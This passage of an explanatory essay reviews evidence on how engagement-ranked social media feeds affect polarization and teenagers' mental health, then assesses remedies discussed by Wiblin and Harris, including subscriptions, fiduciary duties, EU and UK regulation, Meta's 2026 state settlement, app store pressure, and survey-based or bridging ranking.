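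The largest experiments took place around the 2020 American election, with Meta's cooperation. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, and gave some of them a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, so ranking does hold attention. On Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts, but more political posts and more from untrustworthy sources. Neither their affective polarization nor their views on issues measurably changed. Bagchi and colleagues objected in 2024 that Facebook had taken emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment, which made its ranked feed look better than usual.

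Liu and colleagues, in *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (2025), built an imitation of YouTube and ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. They gave some participants balanced recommendations and others slanted ones, then asked for their opinions on policy. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on those opinions, at least over a short session.

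In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues found that the ranking of posts affected how people felt about the other party. During the 2024 campaign, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that used a language model to spot posts expressing hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms. The extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and up for others. Over ten days, seeing fewer of them made people about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compared this to roughly three years of change in such feelings in the United States.

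In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from chronological to ranked became more conservative in some of their views and were, for example, about five percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress. People who switched from ranked to chronological did not become less conservative. This seems to be partly because the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking stopped. Neither switch affected how much people disliked the other party.

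That asymmetry affects how to interpret the 2020 experiments. Nearly everyone in them had already used a ranked feed for years, and the researchers only switched it off. If the ranking's influence persists in the accounts people follow and the opinions they have formed, switching it off for three months could show no effect even if it had mattered a great deal.

The other disagreements probably have more to do with what the researchers changed than with how long the studies ran, since ten days produced an effect and three months did not. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts but adds politics and unreliable news, and these changes may offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts most likely to cause hostility, so they showed that such posts affect people, but not how many of them X's ranking adds. Milli and colleagues partly addressed that question by finding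 that Twitter's ranking raised hostility.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Liu and colleagues measured opinions on policy, which can stay the same while feelings about opponents get worse. And some of the null results don't rule out small effects. In *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (2023), Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. If party ratings have a standard deviation of about 20 points, the two-point change on X is 0.1 standard deviations, which is below that threshold.

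All of these experiments also miss effects that everyone shares. Suppose, hypothetically, that engagement ranking has made Americans six points colder toward their opponents by leading politicians and news outlets to be nastier, and another half a point colder through each person's own feed. An experiment that changes a few thousand feeds would detect only the half point, because everyone in it lives with the same politicians and news outlets. Facebook's own research described another shared influence, hyperactive users. Horwitz and Seetharaman reported that someone who interacted with 1,500 posts had more influence on the ranking than someone who interacted with 15, and that these hyperactive accounts were far more partisan than average.

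The blind spot may not hide any effect. Comparing whole countries is the obvious alternative, and the results fit poorly with Harris's argument. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2022), by Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, examined twelve wealthy democracies over four decades. Dislike of opposing parties rose fastest in the United States, but it fell in several countries with the same platforms, including Australia, as Wiblin had suspected. Social media could still have made polarization worse than it would otherwise have been in every country, but it can't be the main thing that determines whether polarization rises or falls.

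### Haidt against Orben and Przybylski

Wiblin told Harris that he had once shared studies linking social media to depression, but had since seen the estimated effects shrink toward zero as the research improved. Harris deferred to the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and said the problem was clearest among girls aged 10 to 14. He added that the film would not have reached so many homes if viewers hadn't recognized their own experience in it. That recognition is a reason to investigate the harm, but it doesn't measure it.

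Much of the evidence for the low estimates comes from Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski. In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), they analyzed surveys of 355,358 British and American adolescents. Researchers can choose among many measures and adjustments, so the pair ran thousands of defensible versions of the analysis instead of picking one. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, an association similar to that of eating potatoes. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, so a teenager one standard deviation above average in use would be about 0.06 standard deviations lower in well-being.

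Haidt and his collaborators replied that this combines social media with television, and girls with boys. They put the correlation for girls and social media alone at roughly 0.15 to 0.2. Haidt's larger argument, in *The Anxious Generation* (2024), is based on timing. The share of American girls aged 12 to 17 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12% in 2010 to about 29% in 2021, as their social lives moved onto smartphones and social media. He also argues that social media harms whole groups. A girl who stays off Instagram still suffers if her friends have stopped meeting in person, so comparing her with them understates the harm.

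The timing fits, but many other things changed in those years, and a correlation can arise because unhappy teenagers go online more. The group argument has better support. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges from 2004 as a natural experiment. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived. Most of these colleges had Facebook before it launched its News Feed in September 2006. If this result is right, social media can do harm without ranking content, perhaps by making it easier for people to compare themselves with others.

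### The newest evidence, and Australia's ban

Recent studies have not settled whether social media harms teenagers' mental health. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata et al., 2025) followed 11,876 American children from the age of nine or ten. When a child's use rose above its usual level, depressive symptoms tended to be somewhat higher a year later, but higher symptoms did not predict more use. One would expect this pattern if social media were doing some harm. But a University of Manchester team led by Qiqi Cheng followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and reported in the *Journal of Public Health* in January 2026 that heavier use did not predict later anxiety or depression.

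The best large experiment involved adults. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Emotional well-being improved by 0.06 standard deviations among about 20,000 Facebook users and by 0.04 among about 15,600 Instagram users. The Instagram benefit was concentrated among women under 25, which fits Haidt's emphasis on young women, although that comparison was exploratory. The results fit fairly well with Wiblin's summary that the average effect is close to zero, but probably not zero, and that some groups may fare worse.

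Australia has since tried something much bigger, barring under-16s from holding accounts on major platforms from 10 December 2025. The government announced in January 2026 that companies had removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts, more than double the number of Australians aged 10 to 15. Many children evidently had several accounts, so the total doesn't show how many stopped using social media. *What can we learn from Australia's social media ban for teens* (Nowak, 2026) reports that only one in four teenagers had planned to stop, and that some had swapped tips on fooling the age checks, such as making a double chin for the camera.

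These findings are about compliance, and the effects on mental health will take longer to establish. The Stanford Social Media Lab is working with the government to evaluate them, but evasion will make them harder to measure. If quitting improves a teenager's well-being by 0.1 standard deviations and a quarter of teenagers quit, the average improves by only 0.025, which researchers might not detect even with a large survey. Comparing 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds is also difficult because they share classrooms and friends. A null result in the first few years would therefore be weak evidence about the effects of a ban that teenagers obeyed.

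The ban also can't isolate Harris's mechanism, because teenagers who lose an account lose messages, likes and photographs of parties along with the ranked feed. Nearly all the research on teenagers has a similar limitation, since it measures time spent or whether people use a platform at all. One exception is an internal Meta study that Jeff Horwitz described for Reuters in October 2025. Meta's researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers and examined what Instagram had shown them. Among the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using the app, 10.5% of what they saw was related to eating disorders or focused on body shape and judgment of it, compared with 3.3% for the rest. The researchers cautioned that they could not tell which came first. Instagram may have made these teenagers unhappy, or teenagers who were already unhappy may have looked at more of this content, which led Instagram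 to show them more of it.

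## Proposals to change the incentives, and what became of them

Wiblin admitted he had no idea what he wanted the companies to do. When he asked what Harris would change as head of Facebook, Harris first called for research. He said the companies have "a monopoly on experimentation" and good reason not to look for harms they would then be responsible for. Over the next hour the two discussed more than a dozen remedies, and companies and governments have since tried versions of several.

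### Who pays

Harris's most drastic proposal was for Congress to ban large platforms from funding themselves through behaviorally targeted advertising. Any company above a certain size would have to charge its users, and a subsidy would provide a basic version for people who couldn't pay. A user who found what they wanted in five minutes would then be worth as much to the company as one who stayed for fifty. Harris also suggested that governments could pay platforms to advance goals such as climate action.

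Wiblin liked the idea of subscriptions at first. He estimated that Facebook earned only tens of cents from an hour of an American's time, so even someone on the minimum wage might pay for a product that served their interests. But he then pointed out that the people most willing to pay are also worth the most to advertisers. Suppose half the users bring in $50 a year each from advertising and half bring in $250. If the company offers an ad-free version at the average, $150, the buyers will mostly come from the second half, and the company will lose $100 on each of them. It has to charge about $250 to break even. The $100 a year that Wiblin used as an example was too low even without this problem, since Facebook's quarterly revenue figures for 2020 add up to about $164 per user in the United States and Canada.

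This objection applies to an optional subscription. Under Harris's ban, there would be no advertising revenue to lose. The danger, which Wiblin also mentioned, would be that many people leave and the network becomes less useful to everyone else. Wiblin also doubted that Facebook would redesign the whole product for the 10% who paid. Harris suggested prices tiered by income, but largely conceded the point about redesign. He compared a paid Facebook to Diet Coke and organic food, and noted that organic food had only about 3% of its market.

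Congress never passed such a ban, but Meta has sold ad-free versions of Facebook and Instagram in the European Union since November 2023, in response to European privacy law. The monthly price on the web was €9.99 at first and fell to €5.99 a year later. Subscribers stop seeing ads, and Meta stops using their data for advertising, but the offer doesn't include a feed ranked for a different purpose. The European Commission fined Meta €200 million over the arrangement in April 2025, in a dispute about whether people who didn't pay had a real choice over their data.

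X changed its ranking for subscribers, but not in the way Harris had hoped. The code Twitter published in 2023 gave extra weight to posts *by* paying users, so a subscription bought a larger audience. Since late 2024, X has also paid creators according to how much paying users engage with their posts, so subscription money can reward engagement just as advertising money can. Wiblin's prediction about the paying minority has held up well. Harris's proposal remains untested because these companies still make most of their money from ads.

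### Duties to users, and access to data

Harris based his legal proposal on asymmetric information. Lawyers and doctors know things that could ruin their clients, so the law makes them fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first. Harris wanted platforms to owe a similar duty to users and to society. Wiblin asked how a court would decide whether Facebook's design had served its users well enough. Harris agreed that this was very difficult but said the duty would at least rule out the advertising model, just as a doctor may not recommend whichever surgery pays the highest commission.

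Harris himself raised another difficulty, that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders. Lina Khan and David Pozen had made this a central objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), arguing that a company like Facebook cannot be loyal to both its shareholders and its users when its profits depend on exploiting the users. Harris suggested replacing the board of directors with a "board of the people", but admitted that he knew of no precedent.

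Wiblin was more worried that a company trying to please whoever is in the White House might manipulate people in worse ways than one trying to make money. Harris said that Facebook already behaved like this, and later events suggest he was right. Zuckerberg wrote in August 2024 that Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressed Meta to remove posts about COVID-19. In January 2025, less than two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking program. None of this required a duty of care. A written duty would give officials another way to pressure companies, but companies could challenge it in court more easily than they can challenge informal requests.

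Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lists particular harms, which avoids most of the problem of definition that Wiblin raised. Companies have to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and of material harmful to children, such as posts encouraging suicide. Since July 2025, services whose recommender systems pose such risks have had to filter this material out of children's feeds. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The EU's Digital Services Act is vaguer. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks," including risks to elections and public debate, which leaves more room for the political pressure Wiblin feared. It also requires them to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. Neither law specifies what a company's default ranking must maximize.

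In July 2024, the US Senate voted 91 to 3 to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have given social media platforms a duty of care toward minors, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

Harris called transparency "table stakes," though he warned that publishing an algorithm helps people game it. Giving data to vetted researchers largely avoids that problem. But Twitter ended free access to its data feed in 2023, and Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts, in 2024. The Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to let qualified researchers study public data, and under rules that took effect in October 2025, vetted researchers can apply for internal data too.

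In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X, for obstructing researchers' access to public data, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements, and selling blue check marks without properly verifying the buyers. The fine could help outsiders find out what X's ranking does, but it doesn't require X to change the ranking. The Commission came closer to Harris's complaint in February 2026, when it announced a preliminary finding, which TikTok can still contest, that the app's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations were addictive by design.

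### Design limits and the Meta settlement

Harris also wanted "humane rules of engagement" that would bind every company, so that none would lose users by going first. One of his examples was a change Twitter made before the 2020 election, which prompted people to add a comment when they retweeted. He believed it had cut resharing by 20-something percent. Two weeks after 80,000 Hours published the interview, Twitter reversed the change. It confirmed a 20% drop in sharing, so the prompt did slow people down, as Harris said. But it didn't make many of them more thoughtful, since Twitter also said that 45% of the added comments were a single word.

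His proposal to deliver notifications in batches has better evidence behind it. *Batching Smartphone Notifications Can Improve Well-Being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) reports a two-week experiment with 237 people. Those who received notifications three times a day felt more attentive and were in better moods than those who received them as usual. People who got none were more anxious about missing something, which favors batching over turning notifications off.

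Harris proposed that companies should earn nothing from minors' attention between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. Wiblin objected that children might use an ad-free app more. Harris replied that the company would no longer have a reason to lure them back, and Wiblin conceded that it might stop sending notifications at night. Wiblin said that actually locking children out would be "pretty aggressive."

Meta has since agreed to do just that. In August 2026, eight days into a trial in Oakland over whether it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, the company settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, without admitting wrongdoing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered final judgment the same day on the settlement, worth up to $17.1 billion, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026). A separate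 agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

The terms resemble Harris's list in several places.

| | Harris in 2020 | Meta's terms for under-18s |
|---|---|---|
| Night | No earning from minors' attention, 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent allows it |
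| Notifications | Batched, unless a person wants the user's attention | Muted in school hours, except direct messages and security alerts, and from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Autoplay | None on any service | Teenagers can turn it off |
| Like counts | Hiding them is "cosmetic" | Hidden |
| Recommendations | None personalized on political topics | Personalized, with the option of a feed that isn't |
| Daily time | No specific limit | Two hours across both apps unless a parent allows more |

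Neither Meta's own summary (2026) nor the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes any change to what the default feed is ranked to achieve. Kopp (2026) criticized the settlement for this in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine*, written for the Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, and argued that attention-capturing design is the business model "working as intended."

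The time limit changes Meta's incentive only for some users. If a teenager would otherwise scroll for three hours and their parents leave the limit in place, Meta gains nothing by making the third hour more tempting. For a teenager who scrolls for 40 minutes, Meta has as much reason as before to turn 40 minutes into 60. The payments don't change the incentive, since they don't depend on how long teenagers scroll. They also come to at most $1.7 billion a year, under 1% of the $201 billion in 2025 revenue reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026).

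The non-personalized feed comes closest to replacing the ranking, but teenagers have to choose it unless a parent requires it. In Jackson (2026), *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University called this a missed opportunity. She said that few people change default settings, that the option covers only the home feed, and that users tend to dislike chronological feeds. She would have preferred a recommender that users could steer by picking topics and people. The default evidently matters to Meta as well. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), the company asked a court to block California's restrictions on personalized feeds for minors, under a 2024 law that requires a parent's consent for such feeds.

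Meta presents the settlement as an extension of its existing work for teenagers, and says it will succeed only if TikTok and YouTube accept the same limits, because teenagers move between apps. Meta is describing the competitive pressure that Harris calls a race to the bottom, which the settlement tries to address directly. If TikTok and YouTube join, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour per app and the nightly block grows to nine hours. The states also receive the last $5.3 billion only if both rivals adopt similar measures and make matching payments.

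Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. TikTok then settled with Alabama for $116.2 million, plus $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle. Common rules are a sensible response to a race among competitors, but here the companies bound by the rules helped write them, and the officials enforcing them receive more money when the same rules spread.

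Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology also told Jackson she worried that Meta will need to collect more data about everyone to identify teenagers, and that its duty to keep sexual content from minors could become a pretext for suppressing posts about LGBTQ+ identity or reproductive health. A legislature might have struggled to impose some of the settlement's terms. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that choosing and arranging other people's posts can be protected speech, though it left open whether this covers feeds that respond only to users' behavior. The settlement avoids that question because Meta agreed to the terms.

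Courts and legislatures elsewhere have acted without the companies' consent. A New Mexico judge ordered some similar changes after a separate lawsuit against Meta. In November 2024, Australia's Parliament passed the under-16 ban, which does not regulate how platforms rank content. Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to enforce the ban or face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

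### Pressure from employees and app stores

Harris hoped that engineers would act if governments did not. He asked job applicants to go to their Facebook interviews and ask what the company was doing to change its business model, so that recruiters would report the question to Zuckerberg every month. As evidence that such pressure works, he said that Facebook had roughly tripled starting salaries over eight years. He gave no source, and competition for engineers across the industry could also explain the increase.

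Former recruiters told CNBC in May 2019 that the share of graduates from top universities who accepted Facebook's offers had fallen from 85% to between 35% and 55% after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained millions of users' data. Facebook said the figures were wrong. Even if they were right, the company was evidently still able to hire, since it grew from about 36,000 employees at the end of 2018 to about 86,000 at the end of 2022. It then cut about 21,000 jobs, which is unlikely to have made applicants more willing to turn down offers.

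Insiders had more effect by disclosing what they knew. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave internal documents to the Wall Street Journal in 2021, and the paper's reporting on them led to the states' lawsuit. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified at the Oakland trial that Meta consistently put profit ahead of safety.

Shareholders had even less leverage than applicants, because Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. Harris therefore placed more hope in Apple and Google, whose app stores nearly every social media company depends on. He suggested that the two companies could tax apps according to how much distraction or polarization the apps cause, and could change the rates every year. Wiblin said he was glad he wouldn't have to set the rates. Neither company has introduced such a tax.

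Apple went ahead with a change that Harris compared to a carbon tax. From April 2021, iPhone apps had to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Meta estimated that this would cost it $10 billion in 2022, and its revenue fell by about 1% that year. So an app store can hurt a platform financially. But Apple's change penalized only tracking across companies, and platforms could still hold people's attention inside their own apps without penalty. If anything, a company that gets less data from other apps has more reason to keep people in its own, where it can still collect data. Zuckerberg told investors in April 2023 that AI recommendations had raised time spent on Instagram by more than 24% since the launch of Reels, its short-video feature.

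Apple also has its own interests. France's competition authority fined it €150 million in March 2025 over how it implemented the tracking prompt. Meta now wants app stores to regulate in a different way, by verifying users' ages and asking parents before a teenager downloads an app.

### Ranking by surveys or cross-party approval

None of these measures replaces engagement as the basis for ranking a feed, but companies have tested replacements. YouTube's Cristos Goodrow described one in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021). In 2012 the company switched from optimizing for views to optimizing for watch time, and views immediately dropped by 20%. It later surveyed viewers to get ratings of one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued." Since few people answer surveys, a model predicts the ratings that everyone else would give. YouTube did this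 while earning most of its revenue from advertising, but it has not disclosed how much weight the predicted ratings get relative to watch time.

Facebook's experience suggests how a company chooses that weight. In November 2020 Roose, Isaac and Frenkel reported in the New York Times that Facebook had asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained a model to demote the bad ones. The model worked, but people opened Facebook less often. The company then approved a weaker version that didn't reduce visits.

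Ranking by cross-party approval, often called bridging, asks whether people who usually disagree both value something. X uses it to decide which Community Notes, short corrections written by users, to show beneath a post. In simplified form, its model predicts a rating as

rating = b + (p × q),

where b is the note's general helpfulness, p is the rater's political position and q is the note's slant. Suppose that raters on the left have p = −1 and those on the right have p = 1, and that 90 people on the left and 10 on the right rate two notes. Everyone on the left gives the first note 1 and everyone on the right gives it 0. Its average is 0.9, but the ratings fit b = 0.5 and q = −0.5. Everyone gives the second note 0.8, so b = 0.8 and q = 0. A simple average favors the first note, and ranking by b favors the second.

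The notes that pass this test seem to be effective. *Community Notes Reduce Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter et al., 2025) estimated that a post received 46% fewer reposts and 44% fewer likes after a note appeared on it. But a note addresses a factual claim, which people on both sides can check. Most posts in a feed are jokes, photographs and opinions, and cross-party approval may be a poor way to decide which of those people should see.

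How much a company loses by adopting a better objective also depends on how long it is willing to wait. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) reviewed the public evidence in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* and found that adding surveys and measures of quality can keep more users coming back than ranking by engagement alone. Facebook's analytics team reported a similar result in 2022 from a test in which it sent some people far fewer notifications. Their use of Facebook fell at first, so the change would have looked like a failure in a test lasting a few weeks. But use recovered over the following months, and after about a year it was higher than it would have been without the change.
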